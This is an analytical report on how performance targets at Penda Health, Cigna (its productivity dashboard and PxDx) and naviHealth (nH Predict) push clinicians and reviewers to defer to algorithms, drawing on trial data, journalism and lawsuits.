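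Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the difference, probably because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

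A panel of Kenyan family physicians again rated the records more highly with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both diagnosis and treatment plan. But the trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic use for patients with fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, though the numbers were small for some of these comparisons. Still, better records did not lead to a measurable improvement for patients, so employers should be cautious about treating good records as proof of good care.

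The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 91.8% safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Ignoring good advice therefore seems to have been a bigger problem at Penda than following bad advice, which supports the decision to encourage clinicians to act on warnings.

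A target of zero would still be a mistake. A typical clinician in the 2025 study had around 80 to 110 visits that started red during the campaign. If 4.2% of those warnings were unsafe, the clinician would have seen about four unsafe ones. To never leave a warning in red, the clinician would have had to follow all four or satisfy the software some other way. The rate rewards agreement with an algorithm, as did the targets that the US company naviHealth tied to an algorithm's predictions.

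Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, and neither study randomly assigned the tracking. Penda could test the effect of tracking by giving AI Consult to everyone but showing only half of the clinicians their personal rates. To find out whether tracking increased deference, Penda would also need physicians to judge a sample of warnings, including resolved ones, and then compare how often clinicians in each half rejected the wrong ones. If 4.2% of warnings are unsafe, physicians would have to review about 1,200 to find 50 unsafe ones. That is feasible for the whole chain but not for each clinician, so Penda could learn whether its workforce had become too deferential but could not rank individuals.

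## Cigna's productivity dashboard for medical directors

While Penda tracked whether clinicians acted on warnings, Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, tracked how quickly its medical directors decided whether to pay for care. The directors mostly reviewed cases that nurses had prepared, so this tracking shows how pressure for speed can affect review but is not direct evidence about automation bias. In a separate Cigna system called PxDx, software compared treatments with diagnoses and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches.

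### How the score worked

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a monthly spreadsheet that one manager called the "productivity dashboard". The investigation, for the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, examined the dashboards for January and February 2022. Cigna shared the spreadsheet with more than 70 doctors, who could compare their figures with their colleagues'.

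Each type of case had a handle time. It was four minutes for a prior authorization (a request for approval before treatment), two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a decision about hospital discharge. Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters worked out a formula:

score = total of (cases of each type × minutes allotted for that type) ÷ minutes worked

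Suppose a doctor works 150 hours in a month and handles only prior authorizations. A score of 100% requires 2,250 cases (9,000 minutes ÷ 4). A score of 70%, which Cigna demanded of Dr. Debby Day, requires 1,575 cases a month, or 18,900 a year. That is one every 5.7 minutes if the doctor spends no time in meetings. ProPublica cites testimony from a lawsuit involving the insurer Aetna that a medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, though the mix of cases there may have been different.

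The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna replied that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that calculations based on it might be too, but did not identify any errors. The formula is very probably right or nearly right, because random mistakes in the copy would have prevented such a close match.

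Cigna described the handle time as the average time its medical directors took, while Day and other former Cigna doctors understood it as the maximum they should take. The two descriptions could both be accurate if managers treated the average as a target. If doctors hurry to meet such a target, the average falls, and any recalculated target will be lower.

According to Cigna, the score measured how much time doctors spent on medical decisions rather than on other work, such as meetings and training. The reporters concluded that it measured pace. In fact, their formula combines the two:

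score = share of working time spent on cases × (allotted minutes ÷ actual minutes per case)

A doctor who spends 70% of the month on cases and keeps exactly to the allotted times scores 70%. So does a doctor who spends 90% of the month on cases and takes 5.1 minutes for each case allotted four. A low score could therefore reflect many meetings, slow work or careful work. However, some doctors scored above 100%, which is possible only by working faster than the allotted times, so pace clearly affected scores. The score did not take into account whether decisions were right.

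### Debby Day's reviews

Day, a physician, became a medical director at Cigna in 2005. Nurses could approve payments themselves, so she received the cases they wanted to deny or were unsure about. She could accept or reject a nurse's recommendation, as a reviewer can with an algorithm's output. She was willing to deny treatment, and early in her time at Cigna she wrote a policy to stop paying for an expensive immune therapy when patients did not need it. She said the policy saved Cigna millions and earned her bonuses and stock options.

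Cigna later moved much of the nursing work to the Philippines, and Day said the files she received contained more and more errors. In one file, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had entered the mother's name instead of the baby's. In another, a nurse recommended denying a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient had an injured hip. Day also handled an appeal in which Cigna had refused to pay for a test because it was unnecessary for a sexually transmitted disease, although the patient had toenail fungus.

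To find such errors, Day had to read medical records, guidelines and studies, and she completed fewer cases than many of her colleagues. In emails to her managers in February 2019, she questioned the use of these metrics. Her boss answered that they had tried to allow more time for complex cases. He also wrote that transaction volume, a dashboard figure similar to the score, was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Day replied that the counting frightened some of the newer doctors, and that they all wanted to know how Cigna measured quality.

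In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan and warned that she could lose her job if she did not complete it. She had to raise her score to at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors. She appealed to human resources, where an employee replied that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had metrics "that he must hold everyone to". In a call Day recorded, the supervisor told her that nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but that her productivity had to rise. She refused to change how she reviewed cases. After taking leave for depression, she retired in 2022.

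Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and told the reporters that it used the dashboard mainly to make sure it had enough medical directors, not to evaluate them or track their speed. It later said managers might use the score as one data point when a doctor differed greatly from colleagues doing similar work. It also said the improvement plan was meant to help Day meet basic standards and that an internal ethics review had found no wrongdoing. Staff planning is a sensible use of such data, but Day's plan required her to reach a particular score, so Cigna evidently also used the score to evaluate at least one doctor.

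Cigna also denied that medical directors' pay depended on denials or handle time. The 2019 email refers instead to transaction volume. If volume was calculated in the same way as the score, the distinction between volume and handle time would have mattered little to doctors, who could raise their volume only by completing more cases per hour or spending more hours on cases. The email does not include the amount of money at stake.

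Day asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but said nobody would tell her. The overturn rate would have been an imperfect measure of accuracy, because patients appeal denials but not approvals, so a doctor who approved everything would have had no decisions overturned. ProPublica reported a congressional committee's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance. Members appealed about one in five denials of prior authorization, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so Cigna or an outside reviewer reversed roughly 16% of all prior authorization denials (0.2 × 0.8). The share of wrong denials could be higher, since some patients with good cases never appeal, or lower, since an appeal may succeed because of new information.

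Cigna could instead have asked a second doctor to recheck a random sample of each doctor's approvals and denials. Without this check, the dashboard cannot show whether the fastest doctors made more mistakes. Day's examples show that errors reached medical directors, but not how many errors her colleagues missed. Two other former medical directors, whom the reporters found independently, agreed with Day that the dashboard made it clear Cigna valued speed. Cigna told the reporters it was reassessing its use of the dashboard because of "inadvertent confusion".

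### Whether a denial is faster than an approval

A score based on speed does not reward denials directly, unlike a target tied to an algorithm's predictions, such as naviHealth's. But Day argued that denying cases was the way to reach the required numbers. The nurse had already written the reasons for denial, so a doctor could paste them in and move on. Day and another former medical director said that people at Cigna called this "click and close". The other director said that overworked doctors sometimes had to do it.

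Cigna said it did not know the term and would not tolerate the practice. It also argued that approving everything would be far quicker. To deny a request, a doctor has to examine the clinical data more closely, draft a letter and possibly consult a senior colleague or phone the patient's doctor.

Cigna compares a careful denial with an unchecked approval, while Day compares an unchecked denial with a careful approval. Either decision is quick if the doctor doesn't read the file. A doctor in a hurry would probably deny, because an approval would contradict the nurse's recommendation and might need explaining. The same pressure could produce wrong approvals if nurses had recommended approval. Tracking speed therefore probably favours whatever recommendation the reviewer receives, which is also the danger when the recommendation comes from an algorithm.

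The table shows how large the effect could be, assuming a careful review takes eight minutes, "click and close" takes one, and the doctor spends all 150 hours on prior authorizations.

| Score | Cases a month | Average minutes per case | Share of cases the doctor can check carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,125 | 8.0 | 100% |
| 70% | 1,575 | 5.7 | 67% |
| 100% | 2,250 | 4.0 | 43% |

On these assumptions, a doctor who checked every case would score only 50%, and one who scored 70% would leave a third of cases unchecked. These results depend on how long a careful review takes and on whether the nurse's wording saves the doctor the extra steps that Cigna describes. If a careful review took four minutes, a doctor could check every case and still score 100%.

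Cigna could settle much of this with its own records. It could compare how long doctors spent on denials and on approvals among the cases that nurses recommended denying. If Day is right, the denials should include many very short reviews, and doctors with higher scores should accept more of the nurses' recommendations. The cases compared would have to be similar, because a difficult request may take longer whatever the decision.

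### Denials in batches with PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is software that checks the bills doctors send Cigna after a test or treatment. It checks whether the diagnosis code on the bill is one that Cigna accepts for that procedure. Cigna automatically pays the claims that pass, and the rest go to a medical director for denial.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. Internal spreadsheets listed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At the four minutes allotted for a prior authorization, the same number would have taken 20,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

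Cigna had previously paid many low-cost claims without question because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told the reporters that reviewing each denial individually would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It added the test. In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

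Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied payment for a $350 blood test. His doctor had suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and the test confirmed it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* disputes the choice of this example, though it expresses little doubt that Cigna and other insurers deny some claims they should pay.

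The software may have applied Cigna's policy correctly in this case. The reason for the test was in the patient's history, so a medical director who saw only the codes could not have found it, however long they spent. Longer handle times for PxDx would therefore help only if doctors also had access to the patient's record and used it.

Cigna disputes much of this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software, not AI or an algorithm, that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the patient has already received the care and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a denied claim. In a longer rebuttal, Cigna added that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that 94% of claims in the system are paid automatically.

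The 94% covers claims that no medical director needed to see. To tell whether the doctors were an effective check, we would need to know how often they overrode the software on the other 6%, and how often they should have. Whether matching codes counts as an algorithm matters little here, since a doctor's signature adds little protection if the doctor doesn't examine the claim. If the former employees are right, the problem was mainly that the job gave these doctors no chance to judge the software's advice, rather than that they were persuaded by wrong advice.

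### The Kisting-Leung lawsuit and official inquiries

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna over PxDx in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that Cigna let software decide instead. Cigna replied that its medical directors did make the decisions.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also held that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that reserves such denials for licensed clinicians. They alleged that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, too little time even to oversee the algorithm. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally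 has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna broke the law or that the 1.2-second figure is accurate.

The judge dismissed other parts of the case. The patients' claims for unpaid benefits failed because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna also gave evidence that it had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung. Those three offered no contrary evidence, and the judge dismissed their claims about the system.

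In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. They said that medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They also argued that clear coverage policies make a quick review possible. This argument is reasonable when the only question is whether two codes match, but less so when the patient's circumstances matter.

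One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). That leaves Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, who want to represent other patients in a class action. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask the court to approve the class action, with the last written arguments on that request to follow in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The case shares many documents and witnesses with a similar lawsuit under way in Connecticut, Snyder v. The Cigna Group.

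Official inquiries began soon after the first news reports. ProPublica reported that in May 2023 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna how many PxDx claims each medical director had denied and how often appeals had overturned those denials. State insurance regulators also took an interest, and two organizations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. By April 2024, according to Rucker and Armstrong, Cigna had given the committee some details and its chair was still monitoring the matter. The US Department of Labor was still examining such practices. HealthLeaders reported that the department is separately investigating how insurers supervise doctors who repeatedly deny mental health coverage, and whether those doctors review cases fairly.

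## naviHealth's length-of-stay targets and the nH Predict algorithm

naviHealth manages nursing-home care for health insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought it in 2020. naviHealth measured its staff by how closely the length of patients' stays matched the prediction of an algorithm called nH Predict, whereas Cigna's dashboard scored doctors on speed, regardless of what they decided. Former employees say that naviHealth staff risked losing their jobs if their patients stayed too long. UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the algorithm to refuse care, and patients are suing over this in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*.

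### From an estimate to a denial

Many older patients go from hospital to a nursing home for a few weeks of daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days of this for people who qualify, and Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative, have to cover the same care. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated how naviHealth manages these stays for the health news site STAT. UnitedHealth gave its own account in a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Together they describe these steps:

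1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, physical abilities and living situation.
2. nH Predict compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million past patients. It estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and what help they will need afterwards.
3. The coordinator sets dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies for coverage.
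4. On each date, the coordinator collects the nursing home's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. A coordinator may approve coverage but may not deny it.
5. The medical director decides whether coverage continues.

naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for these continuing stays and 122 medical directors, who also rule on requests for admission. Both groups are reviewers. nH Predict's output is a number of days, so they override it by letting coverage run past the predicted date.

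In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a length-of-stay estimate of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes from that month recorded severe pain and showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified for coverage. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". This was before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and one case can't show how often directors reasoned this way, but it shows that the estimate could reach the person who made the final decision.

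The estimate can also affect coverage through step 3, even if the director never sees it. UnitedHealth acknowledges that nH Predict helps to set the review dates, and coverage can end only after a review. A patient with an estimate of 14 days may therefore face a first decision a week earlier than an equally ill patient with an estimate of 21 days. Each additional review also increases the risk of losing coverage wrongly. If a director wrongly ends coverage in 10% of reviews, that risk is 10% for a patient who has one review and 27% for a patient who has three (1 − 0.9³).

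According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day nH Predict projected. Under a training document, coordinators were to mention the date on their first visit and discuss it again 24 to 48 hours before a denial. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators used their own clinical judgement to set the schedule, and that Medicare requires regular assessments anyway. Both accounts could be true if coordinators were formally free to choose another date but had reasons not to.

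### The 1% target

One such reason was a performance target. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth wanted coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it lowered the limit to less than 1%. The calculation covers all of a coordinator's patients together:

variance = (days patients stayed − days predicted) ÷ days predicted

If nH Predict allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay for no more than 101 days under the target. A presentation to a larger group of employees showed monthly results against the target, how many patients coordinators managed, and how often they met patients in person.

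One coordinator had 27 patients at a time, and sometimes as many as 40. If each of the 27 had an estimate of 17 days, the estimates would total 459 days, and the coordinator would have about four and a half extra days to share among all of them. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient with an estimate of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medication for another 16 days. Covering that patient's treatment would have taken more than three times that allowance.

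Three former coordinators said that missing the target exposed them to discipline, including dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. naviHealth dismissed one of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, in the spring of 2023. She said it was for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. The other two spoke anonymously. The evidence for the target is strong because more than one company document includes it, but the evidence for punishment is weaker. It comes from a few former employees, and naviHealth had more than one reason for dismissing Lynch.

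A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. If a coordinator missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into the reasons, but they would not apply it to an individual patient or judge an employee by it alone. Using the figure to decide whose cases to examine would be sensible, but the target appeared in a document setting out an individual coordinator's goals for the year, and Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her, "you have to do less than 3."

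Other instructions also made it harder to depart from the projection. If a nurse at the home argued that a patient was not safe to leave, one training document suggested answering that the projection came from similar patients and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. That may be so, but the question made the prediction the default and left the nurse to prove it wrong.

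### Scoring agreement with the algorithm

A reviewer with a speed target can in principle reject every wrong output and still do well by working fast enough. A target for agreement doesn't allow this, because each added day worsens the score equally, whether or not the extension is justified. Suppose three coordinators each have 100 patients with an estimated stay of 17 days, ten patients in each group need ten more days, and the medical directors accept whatever the coordinators propose.

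| | What the coordinator does | Variance | Meets the 1% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator A | Ends every stay on the predicted day | 0% | Yes |
| Coordinator B | Extends the ten stays that need it | 5.9% | No |
| Coordinator C | Extends ten stays chosen at random | 5.9% | No |

B catches every wrong prediction but gets the same failing score as C, while A catches none and passes. The calculation uses the algorithm's own estimate as the right answer, not a reference standard.

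naviHealth could object that some patients recover faster than predicted, and that their unused days would offset B's extensions. This is a fair point, and it is presumably why the target applies to the whole caseload. But it works only if the predictions are right on average for that coordinator's patients. A coordinator whose patients are frailer than the data suggest would fail year after year. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni made a similar point to Ross and Herman about patients, warning that a cut-off based on an average does most harm to the neediest.

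A coordinator can also miss the 1% target by chance. If the predictions are right on average but the errors for individual patients have a standard deviation of eight days, a coordinator who always has 27 patients staying about 17 days each would miss the target in about 44% of months and 30% of years, even if every patient stayed exactly as long as they needed. To meet it reliably, the coordinator would have to persuade some patients to leave early.

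The 2023 document added that the 1% included "short stays", when a patient chooses to recover at home or soon returns to hospital. If naviHealth counted these like other stays, a patient with an estimate of 17 days who returned to hospital after three would have improved the coordinator's score, because the 14 unused days could offset days that other patients stayed beyond their estimates. The 2022 document did not mention short stays, so it is hard to tell how much stricter the target became when the limit fell from 3% to 1%.

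A target like this can also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If staff try to discharge patients on the predicted day, more patients will leave on that day, and the records will appear to confirm the prediction. If those stays were added to the database, they would affect later estimates too. The data were already imperfect. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay depends on things like family support and whether the patient can afford to remain. naviHealth could not point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed study of how well the predicted dates matched patients' outcomes.

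Several of the coordinators in these accounts thought nH Predict was useful but disagreed with it about particular patients, and followed it because of the target. This doesn't fit the usual description of automation bias, but in the records their decisions would look the same as those of someone who trusted the algorithm completely. Warnings about over-reliance or better explanations would not have helped them much, because they already doubted the output.

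The medical directors, who reviewed cases next, did not always correct these decisions. In 2021, employees complained in internal messages that directors were going against coordinators' recommendations and ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains directors to read all the documents in a case.

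### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth Group argues in its February 2026 filing that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care. It describes the algorithm as a planning tool that helps coordinators arrange, for example, home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient. New directors train for eight to twelve weeks. The company also agreed to give the patients' lawyers documents showing that directors' pay did not depend on the number or percentage of requests they approved or denied.

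The point about pay matters because a bonus for denials would give directors an obvious reason to deny coverage. But it concerns only directors, and the 1% target applied to coordinators. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny coverage. They do, however, affect which cases directors see. If a coordinator approves more days, coverage continues without a director seeing the case, but if the coordinator refers it, a director can deny it. A target that discouraged approvals could therefore lead to more denials even if every director judged each case independently.

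The company's account of admission requests is less complete. Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, declared under oath that from 2019 until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a medical director. UnitedHealth's lawyers wrote that directors never relied on nH Predict to deny such requests, citing a paragraph of Druga's declaration. In that paragraph, she describes staff running the reports and gives the date they stopped, but doesn't address whether directors relied on them.

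### UnitedHealthcare's rising denial rates

The best-known statistics on naviHealth also concern admission requests. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used data from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 1.4% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility (the kind of nursing home that provides this care) in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, nine times the 2019 rate. Over the same period, its denial rate for all requests rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

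| Share of admission requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing facilities | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing facilities | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

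The other two insurers saw no such rise for nursing facilities, so something probably changed at UnitedHealthcare, but the figures don't show that nH Predict was responsible. Humana has also contracted with naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose for rehabilitation units and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. These two types of facility account for about 40% of the increase of roughly 52,000 denials between 2019 and 2022. If UnitedHealth is right, much of the increase must have another cause.

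One possible cause is a set of rules that Ross and Herman described in December 2023. naviHealth had barred its front-line staff from approving nursing care for most permanent nursing home residents and for certain patients with dementia. Requests for these patients went straight to medical directors, who almost always refused them, according to current and former employees. naviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex enough to need a physician. It also said it did not know its denial rates, which is surprising because it tracked lengths of stay to within 1%.

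The timing is also uncertain, because the subcommittee treats 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare, while UnitedHealth dates the start of naviHealth's work to July 2019. Medicare relaxed some admission rules during the pandemic, which may have changed the mix of requests. The table can't show whether the 1% target led to stays ending too early, because it covers patients seeking admission and the target concerned patients already in a nursing home.

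A higher denial rate may mean more wrong denials or fewer wrong approvals. The same question arises with another tool, an "auto authorization model" that UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021 and that Senate staff found in the company's records. The model sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a human reviewer, based on how often reviewers denied the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much the company would save by not paying for a review.

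According to minutes from April 2021, testing had produced "faster handle times" and more denials, and the additional denials resulted from evidence against approval that the original review had missed. A committee tentatively approved the model the following month. The Senate staff found no sign that the model itself denied requests, but clinicians who used it denied more of them.

The minutes could be right, since a tool that finds overlooked evidence would help reviewers catch wrong approvals. But clinicians may also have deferred to whatever the software showed them, especially if they spent less time on each case. To tell the difference, UnitedHealthcare would have needed independent physicians to judge the requests whose outcome had changed. The physicians would also have needed to check for overlooked evidence in favour of approval, because a tool that finds only reasons to deny will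 raise the denial rate however accurate it is.

### The alleged 90% error rate

Many news stories and social media posts have repeated that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. This is an allegation from the Lokken lawsuit. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains where it comes from, although Potter is a critic of insurers. According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed ended in a reversal, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Taking both figures as shares of denials gives:

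share of all denials reversed = 0.2% × 90% = 0.18%

Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. No independent reviewer would examine the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. The reversal rate cannot narrow this range because patients choose which denials to appeal, and those with a strong case or a determined family are more likely to do so.

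A random sample avoids this problem. Government inspectors checked a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 and found that insurers should have approved 13% of the denied requests, according to the subcommittee. By contrast, Potter reports that more than 80% of appeals against such denials succeeded in 2023. The years differ, and neither figure is specific to nH Predict, but the gap suggests how unrepresentative appeals can be. The rate could well be above 13% for nursing-home care, which the inspectors identified as one of the areas where wrong denials were most likely.

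The 0.2% figure is also doubtful, at least for patients already in a nursing home. Ross and Herman report more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 against Medicare Advantage plans that were ending rehabilitation care. If 0.2% of such decisions were appealed, the plans would have made over 110 million of these decisions, in a programme with about 30 million members. The 0.2% presumably covers many other kinds of denial.

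Even a reliable error rate for denials would not measure nH Predict's errors, because the algorithm only estimates how many days of care a patient will need, and a physician makes the denial. The estimate can be accurate and the denial still wrong if, for example, the patient develops an infection in the last week. Estimates that are far too long may also go unnoticed, because patients don't appeal extra coverage. To measure the algorithm's errors, independent clinicians would have to judge when each patient in a random sample no longer needed nursing care, without knowing the predicted date. Their dates could then be compared with the algorithm's.

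One patient can also account for several appeals. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor, was recovering from brain surgery in 2022 when naviHealth began issuing denials. His wife won two appeals and lost a third a few days later. Bent went home with a fever and was in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. In the statistics, his case counts as two reversals and one correct denial. A former coordinator said that a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. naviHealth explained that an obstacle to going home may have disappeared in the meantime, or that it disagreed with the outside reviewer.

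naviHealth also counted appeals for each coordinator. Lynch recalled hearing from a supervisor that her appeals were high, and being asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. A high number could draw attention to coordinators who refer too many patients for denial. But it also depends on how persistent families are, and a coordinator can lower it by talking patients out of appealing. Appeals typically added several days to a stay, so they would have hurt the coordinator's length-of-stay figure as well. A coordinator whose patient successfully challenged a wrong denial could thus look worse on two measures.

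### The order to hand over staff records

The Lokken case began in November 2023. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, had received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealthcare promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The patients argue that the company used nH Predict instead.

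To support this, they asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its employees. UnitedHealth offered only the criteria for evaluating medical directors and the documents on their pay. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled that the coordinators' records were directly relevant (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). She ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care, but not for all naviHealth employees. She also ordered it to name the coordinators and directors involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. She did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

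These records could show what interviews with a few former employees cannot. If the employees are right, coordinators with high variances should have had worse evaluations and more warnings than otherwise similar colleagues, and the difference should have grown as naviHealth tightened the target. The cases of the 300 patients could show whether denials cluster around the predicted dates. Some clustering would be natural even without pressure, because a good estimate should fall close to the day when patients stop qualifying. A large increase in clustering after the target took effect would be harder to attribute to accurate estimates.

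However, the files may contain little useful detail. Julie Karger, a UnitedHealth personnel director, declared that they generally do not include managers' notes or detailed reasons for a dismissal, and that the reason may appear only as a code such as "involuntary". Performance reviews and the monthly variance figures would probably be more informative.

UnitedHealth missed the original deadline of 30 March, citing the volume of data and the age of some records, and the judge gave it until 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In early May, an *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave it more time. The delays also affected the patients, and the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action.

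In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price regulators have accepted. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September records that Elkins allowed the change and moved the patients' expert deadline to 14 October. At that point the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

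## Experiments on accountability, record keeping and legal liability

Some naviHealth coordinators followed an algorithm they doubted because their managers measured how far they departed from it. The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from the effects of caseloads, training and software quality in a real company. Researchers can isolate it in an experiment by giving similar people the same wrong output and changing only what they are held accountable for.

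Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, which means judging people on whether their decisions turned out to be right, from process accountability, which means judging them on how they reached those decisions. Checking whether a radiologist looked at a scan before seeing the AI result is an example of process accountability. A target like naviHealth's provides neither kind, since it only measures how closely a decision matches the algorithm's output.

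### Students and pilots with an unreliable flight aid

In a thesis on accountability, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on how it affects people who work with automated systems. The best-known experiment is still the one Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the simulated flights the group used. Students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges were always right.

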